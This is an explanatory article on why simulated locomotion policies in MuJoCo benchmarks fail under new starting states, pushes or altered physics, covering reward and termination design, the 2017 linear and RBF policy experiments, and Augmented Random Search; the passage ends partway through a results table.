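# Why simulated locomotion policies fail when the starting state or the physics changes

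## The locomotion tasks and what it means to perturb them

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise later scores. Making simulated robots run forward became a standard test for such algorithms in the mid-2010s. In these tasks, the policy turns the robot's observed state into joint commands, and a good one keeps the robot running until time runs out. But many such policies let the robot fall when it starts in an unfamiliar pose, is pushed, or has a heavier or weaker body than it had in training.

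Much of the evidence comes from six tasks that run on the physics engine MuJoCo. DeepMind bought MuJoCo in 2021 and made it open source in 2022, according to the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium. Gymnasium is the software library that connects learning algorithms to these and many other simulated tasks, and *Gymnasium* (2024) presents it as a standardized platform for the field. PyBullet, another simulator, has its own versions of most of the six tasks.

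### The six robots

Hopper is a two-dimensional, one-legged robot with a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot, joined by three hinges. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page lists eleven inputs to the policy: the height and tilt of the torso, the three hinge angles, and six velocities. The inputs exclude horizontal position, so the same stride produces the same inputs anywhere on the track. The policy outputs a torque between −1 and 1 for each hinge, 125 times per simulated second.

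The reward at each step is 1 + v − 0.001|a|², where v is the forward speed in metres per second and |a|² is the sum of the squared torque commands. The constant 1 is the survival bonus. The last term penalises effort, but with three torques of size 1 at most it never exceeds 0.003, so the reward depends almost entirely on staying up and on speed. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. A hopper that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps gets a return of about 1,000, so a return of 1,000 in a results table may come from a robot that never hopped. The page's reward threshold of 3,800 corresponds to an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second over a full episode.

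An episode ends early if the robot meets a termination condition. For Hopper, the main conditions are that the torso drops to 0.7 m or less (it starts at 1.25 m) or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11°) or more. Otherwise the episode ends after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds.

Walker2d adds a second leg to the same kind of body, and its torso can tilt much further, up to 1 radian (57°), according to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with a front and a back leg, and Swimmer is a chain of three links in a viscous fluid. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* and *Swimmer* pages, neither task has a survival bonus or ends an episode when the body falls. Ant (a four-legged body) and Humanoid (two legs, two arms) move in three dimensions, and both have a penalty for hard contact forces, according to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* and *Humanoid*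 pages. The table lists the default settings of version 5, the current version in the documentation.

| Task | Torques | Observed numbers | Reward per step | Reset noise | Early end | Full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 11 | 1 + v − 0.001\|a\|² | ±0.005 | torso at 0.7 m or below, or tilt of 0.2 rad | 8 s |
| Walker2d | 6 | 17 | 1 + v − 0.001\|a\|² | ±0.005 | torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilt beyond 1 rad | 8 s |
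| HalfCheetah | 6 | 17 | v − 0.1\|a\|² | positions ±0.1, velocities normal with s.d. 0.1 | never | 50 s |
| Ant | 8 | 105 | 1 + v − 0.5\|a\|² − contact cost | positions ±0.1, velocities normal with s.d. 0.1 | torso outside 0.2–1.0 m | 50 s |
| Humanoid | 17 | 348 | 5 + 1.25v − 0.1\|a\|² − contact cost | ±0.01 | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m | 15 s |
| Swimmer | 2 | 8 | v − 0.0001\|a\|² | ±0.1 | never | 40 s |

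Ant has no limit on tilt, so an ant that lands on its back with its torso above 0.2 m keeps collecting the bonus. The height windows only make sense for one particular body. The example in Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lowers the Humanoid task's window to 0.275–0.5 m to load the OP3, a small commercial humanoid. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, while version 5 uses 1.9 for both. Anyone who runs an old Walker2d policy in version 5 is therefore testing it on altered physics, perhaps unintentionally.

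The size of the survival bonus strongly affects what a policy learns. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained the PyBullet walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then scored every policy without the bonus. The default of 1 did best by a clear margin. With no bonus, training tended to produce a robot that falls forward, and with a bonus of 5, one that balances and never takes a step. The bonus makes running learnable, but it also rewards the policy for never leaving the upright states. They used only one learning algorithm (TD3), so the exact numbers may not carry over to others.

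### How narrow the start is

Every episode begins from one fixed pose plus a small random offset, the reset noise. The start-state distribution is the probability distribution from which that first state comes. In Hopper each joint angle starts within 0.005 radians of zero, or 0.29° either way. In the Hopper model file, which bailiping copied out in *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020), the thigh and lower-leg hinges can turn from −150° to 0° and the foot hinge from −45° to 45°. So the noise covers a band 0.57° wide out of a range of 150° for two of the joints, and out of 90° for the third: 0.4% and 0.6%. Taking the three joints together, the box of starting angles has about one ten-millionth of the volume of the box of permitted angles. (Plenty of those permitted poses are useless for hopping, so this overstates what a robust policy would need to cover. It does not overstate it by a factor of ten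 million.)

HalfCheetah, Ant and Swimmer start with twenty times as much noise, up to 5.7° per joint, but the robot is still close to its designed pose. Reda and colleagues describe the default start in many locomotion benchmarks as "nearly deterministic".

The narrow range of starting states has a historical reason. Hopper goes back to work by Erez, Tassa and Todorov on model predictive control, which continually computes a new plan from the robot's current state. Such a planner loses little from a narrow range of starting states, because it can plan again after a stumble. A policy is trained in advance, and in an unfamiliar state it can only extrapolate from familiar ones. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) argued that researchers kept a notion of success from planning that was not appropriate when they moved these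 tasks to reinforcement learning.

### Why return depends only on visited states

The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), a start-state distribution ρ₀, and the dynamics f, the physics that produces the next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The next state can be partly random, but *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots* (Andersson and Doherty, 2019) points out that the standard control benchmarks are usually deterministic, meaning that s′ = f(s, a) and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

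Training looks for a policy π with a high expected return,

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ], with s₀ drawn from ρ₀,

where T is the length of the episode. (Many algorithms also discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, which changes nothing in what follows.) Now let d_π(s) be the share of its time that policy π spends in state s when it starts from ρ₀. This is the visited-state distribution. If an early end counts as a state that pays zero from then on, the expected return becomes

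J(π) = T × (the average of r(s, π(s)) over states drawn from d_π).

The formula contains no term for a state that π does not visit. Suppose a second policy takes the same action as π in every state that π visits, and arbitrary actions everywhere else. From the same start, both policies take the same first action and reach the same second state, where they again take the same action, and so on to the end. The two runs are identical, so both policies earn the same training reward, even if one would get up from the ground after a fall and the other would thrash.

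Learning algorithms share this limitation. Rajeswaran and colleagues used a policy gradient method, which runs the current policy, estimates whether the action in each visited state turned out better or worse than usual, and changes the policy's parameters to make the better actions more likely. Each update uses only states from the latest runs. It also changes the policy's actions in other states, because the same parameters apply to all states, but no reward from those states corrects the changes. Exploration helps a little, because the policy adds random noise to its actions during training, which makes the robot wobble around its path, and the policy learns to correct wobbles of about that size.

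The termination condition limits which states the algorithm can learn from. In default Hopper, an episode ends once the torso drops to 0.7 m, so the algorithm never sees an action taken from the ground, even early in training, when the robot falls constantly. Algorithms that estimate the future value of each action, such as TD3, also include termination in their targets. The target for an action is y = r + γ·I·Q(s′), where Q(s′) is the estimated value of continuing from the next state and I is 0 if the episode terminated there and 1 otherwise. The target therefore assigns no future value after a fall, even if the robot could easily have stood up. When an episode instead ends at a time limit, the robot could have kept running. Reda and colleagues found that setting I to 1 at time limits improved results markedly, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah.

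Andersson and Doherty consider the extreme case, in which the physics is deterministic and the start is a single state. The best policy then reduces to one trajectory, and what the policy would do off that trajectory doesn't affect its score. They also tested a toy problem in which a robot had to reach a goal among three obstacles. When the obstacles moved and the starting state varied, PPO, a popular algorithm, needed at least ten times as much experience as in the static version. Because both changed at once, the result doesn't isolate the effect of varying the start, but it gives some idea of why benchmark designers might prefer a narrow range of starting states.

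### Gaits and three ways to disturb them

A steady run is a repeating path through state space. Apart from horizontal position, the hopper's state (its heights, angles and velocities) returns to nearly the same values once per hop. If nearby states also return to that path, the path is a limit cycle. The basin of attraction is the set of all states from which a policy gets back to its gait. The basin depends on both the policy and the body, so the same policy on a heavier robot has a different basin, or no stable gait to return to.

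Rajeswaran and colleagues called the policies that come out of the standard tasks "trajectory centric" because they perform well on the narrow set of states they visit in training but are liable to fall after even a small push. In the terms above, these policies have a limit cycle with a small basin. A perturbation is any departure from the training conditions at test time, and researchers use three kinds.

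The first perturbation replaces the start-state distribution ρ₀ and leaves the physics unchanged, so it tests whether the new start state lies in the basin.

A push is an outside force applied to the body for a short time during the run. While it lasts, the robot's motion depends on that force as well as on its own torques. Once it stops, the Markov property means that the rest of the episode is the same as if it had begun in the state the push produced. Pushes mostly disturb velocities, whereas altered starting poses mostly disturb angles, and a policy may handle one far better than the other. A push that is harmless while the foot is on the ground can make the robot fall if it comes in mid-air.

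Altered dynamics means new masses, friction or motor strength, and the change persists. The robot may begin in a familiar state and take the action that used to be right, but at every step it ends up in a slightly different state than that action used to produce. In most of the six tasks, the policy can't observe the change directly. Hopper's eleven-number observation, for example, doesn't include its mass, so the policy can only respond to the effects of a change in mass.

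If the robot falls after any of these perturbations, the fall alone does not show whether a better policy could have recovered. The state may be unrecoverable for every policy, because the motors are too weak or the ground is too close, or this particular policy may not have learned how to recover from it. A policy's basin always lies inside the set of recoverable states, and better training could at best expand the basin to fill that set. Finding one policy that recovers from a state is enough to show that the state is recoverable. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained hoppers that get up off the ground, in a version of the task with a different reward and no termination condition, so Hopper's body is probably capable of recovering from lying down. Showing that a state is unrecoverable is much harder, since a failed search for a recovering policy may only mean that the search was poor.

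The termination condition complicates this further. If a tester starts the default hopper with its torso tilted by 0.3 radians, the tilt already exceeds the 0.2-radian limit, so the episode ends at once whatever the policy does. The very low score gives no information about balance. When testing robustness, it is usually better to switch the condition off and measure distance or time upright.

### A one-dimensional example

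All of this already happens in a system with one number for its state. Let x be the distance from balance, u the command, and b the strength of the motor:

x′ = 1.2x + bu.

Without control, x grows by 20% per step, just as a leaning robot leans further. The policy u = −kx pushes back in proportion to the lean, which gives x′ = (1.2 − bk)x. So x shrinks towards zero if 1.2 − bk lies between −1 and 1, which requires bk to be between 0.2 and 2.2.

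With b = 1 in training, a gentle policy with k = 0.3 multiplies x by 0.9 at each step, while a firm one with k = 1.2 sends x to zero in a single step. Suppose both receive a reward of 1 − x² per step for 1,000 steps, and x starts within 0.005 of zero, as with Hopper's reset noise. The firm policy then loses at most 0.000025 of a possible 1,000 and the gentle one at most 0.00013, a difference too small to see on a learning curve.

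If the motor changes so that b is 0.5, the gentle policy has bk = 0.15, which is too little, and x grows by 5% per step. The firm policy has bk = 0.6, which is more than enough. If b is 2 instead, the gentle policy has bk = 0.6 and settles faster than it did in training, while the firm policy has bk = 2.4 and overshoots, landing 20% further out on the opposite side at each step. So two policies with practically the same return fail under opposite changes, and neither can be called more robust without specifying the change.

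Real motors have limits, so suppose that u cannot exceed 1 in size. With b = 1, the hardest possible push against a positive x gives x′ = 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 5. No policy recovers from any x above 5, so a test that starts there measures nothing about the policy. Below 5, both the gentle and the firm policy recover, since x shrinks even when the push is capped at 1. The boundary is at 5b in general, so halving b lowers it to 2.5. This makes a failure under altered dynamics harder to interpret. With b at 0.5, the gentle policy starts from 0.005, drifts outwards, and passes 2.5 after 128 steps. No policy could recover from there, although a firmer one could have recovered from any earlier step.

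A third policy uses k = 1.2 when x is within 0.1 of zero and does nothing otherwise. In training, x never gets beyond 0.005, so this policy earns exactly the same return as the firm policy. If it starts at x = 0.2, a state from which recovery is easy, x is past 5 after eighteen steps.

A linear policy, whose action is a matrix times the observed state plus a constant, can have the same problem without the third policy's artificial hole. This can't happen in one dimension, where the value of k near zero fixes the action everywhere up to the motor's limit, but it can when the policy observes many numbers. Humanoid's 348 inputs include the mass of each body part, and in training a given mass is always the same number m. A linear policy multiplies m by some weight w and adds a constant c, so only the sum wm + c affects the torque. If w increases by any amount and c decreases by m times that amount,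 every action in training stays the same, and so does the return. But if the body part becomes 1 kg heavier, the torque shifts by w, which the training reward did not determine. The policy's good return from its narrow start therefore doesn't show how the robot will behave after the change.

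## The 2017 experiment with linear policies, pushes and wider starts

A neural network passes its input through several layers of adjustable weights, which lets it represent very complicated policies. In 2017, Rajeswaran and colleagues doubted that the standard tasks needed such policies, although most researchers credited neural networks for the progress on simulated running. They trained two much simpler kinds of policy on the six tasks and compared the returns with published returns for neural networks. Then they changed the tasks so that the robots had to get up off the ground or turn around, and measured how far the robots still travelled after a push.

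### The linear and RBF policies

The linear policy draws its action a from a normal distribution centred on a linear function of the observed state s:

a ~ N(Ws + b, σ²).

W has one row per joint and one column per observed number, b holds one constant per joint, and σ is the size of the exploration noise. Training adjusts all three. For Hopper, W and b together contain only 36 numbers (3 × 11 + 3). Without the noise, the policy outputs the mean action, Ws + b.

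A policy this simple has no clock or memory, so the rhythm of its gait comes from the body. The torques move the legs, which changes s, and the new s changes the torques. Contact with the ground provides the abrupt switch between standing and flight.

A linear policy can't treat neighbouring states in unrelated ways, because its mean action halfway between two states is always the average of its mean actions in those two states. For example, no choice of W and b can give a fallen walker a strong knee torque in the same direction in two poses and none in the pose exactly between them.

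The RBF policy gets around this by first turning the state into a list of random waves:

yᵢ = sin(pᵢ·s/ν + φᵢ), a ~ N(Wy + b, σ²).

Each pᵢ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and each φᵢ is a random shift between −π and π. The algorithm draws them before training and then keeps them fixed, so training again adjusts only W, b and σ. The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the waves rise and fall across state space, and Rajeswaran and colleagues set it to roughly the average distance between observed states. RBF stands for radial basis function, a smooth bump around a point. A large enough sum of random waves can approximate a sum of such bumps. With 500 waves, a policy for Walker2d has 3,006 numbers in W and b, compared with 108 for the linear policy.

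Far from the states seen in training, the linear policy's action keeps growing with distance until it reaches the torque limit. The RBF policy's action stays bounded because it is computed from sines, which never exceed 1, but it may still not be sensible.

### The natural policy gradient

Both kinds of policy learned by the natural policy gradient, an older method than most of its competitors. Each update has four steps.

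The algorithm first runs the current noisy policy for a batch of episodes. To judge each action, it then uses V(s), an estimate of the future reward from state s, fitted to earlier episodes. The error of that estimate at step t is

eₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and the advantage of the action is a weighted sum of this error and the later ones, Aₜ = eₜ + γλeₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²eₜ₊₂ + …, where γ is the discount factor. With λ = 0 the advantage depends entirely on V, which may be wrong. With λ = 1 it depends on all the rewards that actually followed, which makes it noisy.

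Next comes the gradient g, the direction in which the policy's parameters should move. It is the average of Aₜ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) over the batch. For the linear policy, the part that belongs to W is the average of

Aₜ(aₜ − Wsₜ − b)sₜᵀ/σ².

If the noise raises a torque above its mean and the result is good, the mean torque in that state goes up.

The last step decides how far to move. The algorithm computes the Fisher matrix F, the average of ∇log π ∇log πᵀ, which measures how strongly the policy's actions change when its parameters change. It then takes the best step Δθ along g that satisfies ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ δ:

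θ_new = θ + √(δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) F⁻¹g.

The limit δ therefore applies to changes in the policy's behaviour, not to the size of the weights. But F is an average over visited states, so the limit only holds for those states. For a policy with a single weight and a single observed number x, F is the average of x² divided by σ², and each update changes the weight by σ√δ divided by the typical size of x. The action then changes by σ√δ in a typical visited state, and by ten times as much in a state where x is ten times as large.

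In the appendix, Rajeswaran and colleagues compared the step-size rule with the simpler update θ_new = θ + αF⁻¹g on wide-start versions of Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d. One value of δ worked on all three, whereas values of α that suited one task often made training diverge on another. They also varied λ on the walker. Setting λ = 0.97 gave fast early learning, and even λ = 1 reached a good final return. A conference reviewer had asked for tests like these, in case small differences from earlier versions of the algorithm explained why linear policies now did so well. The step-size result makes that explanation fairly plausible.

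### Scores on the standard tasks

The table gives the final returns on the standard tasks, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. Rajeswaran and colleagues took the networks' scores from the Gym website rather than training the networks themselves. Those networks were trained with TRPO, a close relative of the natural policy gradient that limits its steps in a similar way.

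| Task | Linear, with noise | Linear, mean action | RBF, with noise | RBF, mean action | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 362 | 366 | 361 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,466 | 3,651 | 3,590 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,810 | 4,149 | 6,477 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 4,881 | 5,234 | 5,631 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 3,980 | 4,607 | 4,297 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 5,873 | 6,440 | 6,237 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

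With its mean action, the linear policy beats the network only on Swimmer. It falls short by 0.5% on Hopper, 0.6% on Humanoid, 6% on Walker2d, 8% on Ant and 14% on HalfCheetah. The RBF policy beats the network on every task except Ant, where it is 4% behind.

With only three seeds, a gap of half a percent is not meaningful, and even a 6% gap may be due to chance. The comparison also depends on whether the website's network scores came from noisy policies. If they did, the columns with noise give the fair comparison. In those columns, the linear policy scores 5.5% below the network on Hopper and about 21% below it on HalfCheetah and Ant, and the RBF policy wins on only three tasks.

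A humanoid that stays up for all 1,000 steps gets a survival bonus of 5,000, which makes some of the policies look more alike than they are. Without it, the mean-action scores are 1,440 for the linear policy, 1,482 for the network and 1,849 for the RBF policy. The linear policy is still close to the network, but the RBF policy's lead over the network grows from 6% to 25%.

The Swimmer result is the most lopsided in the table and probably the least informative. Other papers also reported poor Swimmer scores from reinforcement learning and much better ones from methods that search over policies directly. Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, traced the poor scores to a badly chosen discount factor and found that standard algorithms with networks did well once they corrected it. So the gap between 366 and 131 most likely comes from a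 training setting rather than a weakness of networks.

HalfCheetah is the only task where the linear form looks like a real handicap. The RBF policy, trained with the same algorithm, scored 60% more than the linear policy and 38% more than the network. The network's score was therefore far from the best possible, so nearly matching it meant less than it might seem.

The main finding still holds after these corrections. A few dozen or a few hundred parameters are enough to make most of these bodies run about as fast as the published networks of the time, and *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* later reported good scores with linear policies and no gradient. A reviewer of the paper by Rajeswaran and colleagues suggested that a linear policy may do well simply because the state space is so narrow. That fits the narrow start-state distribution,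 since a linear function can approximate almost any smooth policy over a small region.

### Prone starts, new rewards and altered bodies

To see what happens when the state space isn't narrow, Rajeswaran and colleagues modified five of the tasks.

| Task | Starting states | Change to the body |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | heading up to 90° off course | none |
| Hopper | upright or lying down | torque |
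| HalfCheetah | as before | mass |
| Walker2d | upright or lying down | torque and mass |
| Ant | heading up to 90° off course | torque and mass |

In the widest version of Hopper and Walker2d, the robot starts on the ground in half of the episodes. The torque change alters the gearing, which sets how much torque a given command produces. The new masses and gearings were the same in training and testing, so they don't test robustness to altered dynamics. They were meant to produce more natural gaits, as was the new reward.

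The modified tasks also have no termination condition. Rajeswaran and colleagues removed it to give the algorithm access to fallen states, and also because termination can interfere with training. Near the edge of the permitted region, two policies with almost the same actions can get very different returns because only one crosses the edge. The return then changes abruptly with the policy's parameters, which makes it harder to optimize. Termination can also mislead the algorithm about the mean action, since exploration noise may be what keeps the robot away from the edge, and the robot then falls when tested without noise.

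The kind of policy mattered more on the wide-start Walker than before. An RBF policy with 500 waves reached the highest return, ahead of a fully connected network, which came second, and RBF policies with 100 and 300 waves. The linear policy moved forward but had trouble getting up, and its gait was less efficient.

The linear policy probably earned a lower return on the wide-start task because of its averaging property. The same W and b must produce both a get-up sequence and a gait, in quite different parts of state space, so a change that helps on the ground also changes the gait. With 500 waves, the policy can adjust its actions on the ground while leaving the upright ones nearly unchanged. The lower return doesn't prove that no good linear policy exists, since a better search might have found a better W. Linear policies learned quickly at first but lost their advantage after a few dozen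 updates, which Rajeswaran and colleagues took as a sign that extra parameters make the search easier.

### The push and heading tests

The robustness test compared policies from different training set-ups. For Hopper and Walker2d, the three set-ups were upright starts with the termination condition, upright starts without it, and wide starts without it. Swimmer never had a termination condition, so its two set-ups were narrow starts and wide starts. Training did not include pushes for any policy.

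In the test, all robots of the same type started with the same positions and velocities. An outside force pushed Hopper and Walker2d forwards or backwards for the first half second, which is about 62 of the policy's actions. The test turned Swimmer's heading by up to 90° to either side. It measured how far the robots travelled.

The policies trained with the termination condition failed when pushes exceeded a certain strength. In most cases the robot stopped moving. The RBF hopper trained from upright starts without the termination condition could recover when a push made it fall forwards, but it never learned to recover from a backward fall. After training with wide starts, it could recover from both. The swimmers that had always started on course failed to adapt to other headings.

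RBF policies generally travelled further than linear ones, but distance depends on both recovery and speed, which makes some of the linear results look odd. The linear walker with wide starts covered a similar distance under almost every push, but never a very long one. The linear hopper with wide starts stayed upright after a gentle push but then made no progress, so it did badly by distance.

The linear swimmer did about equally well whether it pointed left or right of its course, while the RBF swimmer did better on one side. The policies' formulas may explain this difference. Mirroring the swimmer flips the signs of its angles and sideways velocities. If the linear policy has constants near zero and gives little weight to forward speed, this also reverses its torques, so the mirrored swimmer makes the mirrored turn. The random shifts φᵢ in the RBF policy break this symmetry.

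Rajeswaran and colleagues concluded in their abstract that linear, RBF and network policies from standard training are all "remarkably brittle", and that networks are no more robust than the others. The distances support the claim of brittleness well for linear and RBF policies, but the plotted comparison is between those two kinds, so the evidence about networks is thinner. Networks are unlikely to be immune, since the argument from visited states doesn't depend on the form of the policy, but the size of their failures could well be different.

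### Which changes the experiment separated

For Hopper and Walker2d, the design allows two clean comparisons if the reward and the body were the same in all three set-ups, as the description suggests.

With upright starts, removing the termination condition was enough for the RBF hopper to learn to recover from forward falls. A robot learning to propel itself forwards often falls on its front, and when the episode continues after the fall, training includes attempts to get up.

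With no termination condition in either set-up, training from wide starts instead of upright ones let the hopper recover from backward falls as well. This effect of the start-state distribution is the paper's best evidence that a policy can only be relied on in states like those it visited. The motors were the same in both set-ups, and the upright-start hopper failed only after backward falls, which were rare in its training. The wide-start hopper's success also shows that this body can recover from a backward fall, so the other hopper's failure was due to its policy.

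Swimmer gives an even simpler comparison, because its body didn't change and it had no termination condition to remove. But the wide-start swimmers were tested on the same range of headings they had trained on, up to 90° to either side. Pushes are a harder test for Hopper and Walker2d, because a robot that falls after a push may land with velocities and joint angles that the prone starts didn't include.

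The experiment can't show how much of the improvement over the standard tasks came from the new reward and the changed bodies, because those changes were made together. Later work suggests that the combination mattered. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, trained Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid using the TD3 algorithm, with and without the termination condition. The robots learned to run only when the condition was in place. Sun and colleagues had removed the survival bonus from the training reward to make the comparison fair, which probably made learning harder, given how badly PyBullet's walker did without a bonus. Even so, switching off termination can prevent a robot from learning to run, and the reshaped reward may partly explain why Hopper and Walker2d still learned in the 2017 experiment.

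Such failures probably happen because much of the training data is wasted. The standard explanation comes from *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to imitate recorded motions. Early in training the character falls constantly, so unless episodes end when it falls, most of the data shows it struggling on the ground. The policy then uses much of its capacity on those states before it has learned to stand.

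Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026) provide the cleanest measurement of what termination does in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*. They trained PPO policies for 100 simulated bodies, using three random seeds for each. An evolutionary algorithm had designed the bodies, some on flat ground, some on rough terrain, and some for pushing a box over rough terrain. The reward was forward speed minus a small effort cost, with no survival bonus, and the starting pose was nearly fixed. In the standard version, an episode ended when the torso dropped below 20% of its starting height. The other version differed only in that falls never ended an episode.

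Removing the rule made ordinary running worse. The bodies from flat ground lost 45% of their reward per step on average, the box-pushing bodies 28%, and the bodies from rough terrain 16%. Part of the loss arose because the scoring still ended episodes at the 20% height. When Qiu and colleagues scored the policies without any height limit, the losses were 36%, 15% and 5%. In that test the flat-ground bodies kept moving, but their gaits were slower and they covered 31.2 m per episode instead of 44.5 m.

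Qiu and colleagues didn't push their robots, so the losses don't directly measure recovery. Removing termination reduced performance even when the robot still learned to run, and the size of the reduction depended heavily on the robot's body. Results from one hopper and one walker may therefore not generalize well to other robots.

### Whether wider starts are enough

Rajeswaran and colleagues called the choice of starting states crucial for generalization. Their experiment doesn't test whether diverse starting states are enough to make a policy robust, because it has no set-up that combines wide starts with the termination condition.

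*KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) includes almost exactly this missing case. It trained a humanoid to copy martial-arts movements and to get up after falls, and its ablations added the components for recovery separately. With random fallen starts and ordinary termination, every episode lasted one step. Adding a tolerance of three seconds (150 steps) before termination extended episodes to about 150 steps, because the robot lay there until the tolerance ran out. The robot learned to stand up and follow the movement for the full 500 steps only when the reward also included terms for height and an upright torso. Without the height term, it followed part of the movement but never recovered from a fall. Without the torso term, training collapsed.

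This ablation used a single movement, and a humanoid is harder to get up from the ground than a one-legged hopper. Still, it separates the effects of changes that the 2017 experiment combined. Fallen starts put the robot into the right states, the tolerance gives it time in them, and the algorithm learns from the reward which actions help. The complete method took about 16,000 training iterations, compared with 2,500 for copying the movement alone.

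Training can also end an episode at a random time after a fall, instead of immediately or never. *Stubborn* (2026), another humanoid method, ends the episode with probability p at each step where the robot is too far from its target motion. The expected number of such steps before the episode ends is 1/p, and the method sets p so that this matches the four seconds a robot needs to get up. For a policy that acts 50 times per second, p would be 1/200. Falls the robot can't recover from then take up less of the data, while a good share of the attempts to get up still have time to succeed.

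Wider starts don't guarantee that the policy will handle every state in that range, either. In Andersson and Doherty's obstacle problem, the starting position was random throughout training, but after 40 million steps the robot still had a hard collision every five to ten minutes. They concluded that wider starts were a step in the right direction and that benchmarks also needed more uncertainty during the episode, such as moving obstacles.

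The 2017 pushes also tested only a limited part of robustness. They came only at the beginning of a run and only along the direction of travel, so the results give little evidence about how the policies handle a push in the middle of a stride. The experiment also used only one wide-start setting, a rather extreme one in which the robot started on the ground in half of the episodes. Later experiments would have to test how recovery improves as the range of starts gradually widens.

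None of the tests changed a robot's mass, friction or motor strength after training, so they don't show whether the hopper could still get up with weaker motors. Rajeswaran and colleagues expected that training on many versions of the physics, or with pushes, could make the policies even more robust, but they left both for later work.

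## Random search over linear policies, and locomotion without feedback

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) presents Augmented Random Search (ARS), which changes the weights of a linear policy at random, compares the returns, and moves the weights towards the changes that earned higher returns. Unlike the natural policy gradient used in the 2017 experiment, ARS does not need noise on every action, an estimate of future reward or a Fisher matrix.

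### Evolution strategies, the forerunner

A method that adds noise to the actions has to estimate which of a thousand noisy actions affected the return. If the noise is instead added to the policy's weights and held fixed for a whole episode, the return alone is enough to evaluate it. This idea is at least 50 years old, and several fields have rediscovered it. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used it to train neural networks on the MuJoCo tasks. Training was fast because the episodes are independent and can run on many processors at once.

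Mania and colleagues set out to remove several extra parts from evolution strategies. The method converted returns into ranks and passed the result to a separate optimizer, Adam. Both steps change the direction of the update, which makes it hard to tell what the method is maximizing. For Swimmer and Hopper, it also restricted the torques to discrete values to encourage exploration. ARS uses the returns themselves, continuous torques and a single matrix of weights.

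### One update of Augmented Random Search

The ARS policy is a = Mz, where z is a normalized version of the observed state and M has one row per joint and one column per observed number. For Hopper, M has 33 entries, all zero at the start. The full version of the method repeats five steps:

1. Draw N random matrices δ₁, …, δ_N of the same shape as M, with every entry from a standard normal distribution.
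2. Run two episodes for each δₖ, one with the weights M + νδₖ and one with M − νδₖ, where ν is a small number. Call the returns rₖ⁺ and rₖ⁻.
3. Sort the N directions by the better of their two returns and keep the top b.
4. Compute σ_R, the standard deviation of the 2b returns that remain.
5. Update the weights:

M_new = M + (α / (bσ_R)) Σ (rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻) δₖ, summed over the b directions.

For Hopper, Mania and colleagues used α = 0.01, ν = 0.025, N = 8 and b = 4, so each update takes 16 episodes. If one direction gives returns of 1,200 and 1,000, and σ_R is 100, that direction moves M by 0.01/(4 × 100) × 200 × δ = 0.005δ, a fifth of the 0.025δ perturbation that the algorithm tested.

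For small ν, the difference rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻ is roughly 2ν times the slope of the return along δₖ, so a sum over many random directions points uphill on average. Without the sorting and scaling, the expected update follows the gradient of a smoothed return, the average return of policies near M. The smoothing probably softens the abrupt changes in return that the termination condition causes. It also favours weights that still work when they are changed slightly. Such weights might make a robot harder to push over, but Mania and colleagues didn't test pushes or altered bodies.

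Dividing by σ_R keeps the steps at a reasonable size. On Humanoid, σ_R rises during training because small changes to the weights of a good policy can make the robot fall early and lose most of its return. Without the division, steps around the 300th update would be about a thousand times larger than at the start. Sorting matters most for Walker2d and Ant. It cut the episodes needed to reach a set return from 89,600 to 24,000 for Walker2d and from 60,533 to 20,800 for Ant.

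The algorithm normalizes the state by subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over all states seen so far in training. Otherwise an input that ranges from 90 to 100 would affect the torques far more than one that ranges from −1 to 1, and equal random changes to their weights would have very unequal effects. Mania and colleagues couldn't train a linear policy for Humanoid without this step.

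Normalization also affects how a policy responds outside its training conditions. If an input's variance is below 10⁻⁸, the algorithm multiplies that input by zero. An ARS policy therefore ignores the masses among Humanoid's inputs, which are constant during training, so a heavier part can't change the torques through its mass input. But the algorithm multiplies an input with a standard deviation of 0.001 by 1,000. If a perturbation moves that input by 0.1, the policy receives a value of 100, probably far larger than any it received in training.

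With the survival bonus in place, ARS found policies that stand still for 1,000 steps, so Mania and colleagues also subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for scoring. They suspected that the bonus was there to help noisy policies, whose random actions keep the body moving anyway, whereas a policy without action noise can stand still. Reda and colleagues, by contrast, found that PyBullet's walker did poorly without a bonus.

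### Scores, computing time and a hundred seeds

The table shows the best return of any ARS run, and the average number of episodes that three methods needed to reach a set threshold.

| Task | Best ARS return | Threshold | ARS | Linear, natural gradient | Network, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 365 | 325 | 427 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 3,909 | 3,120 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
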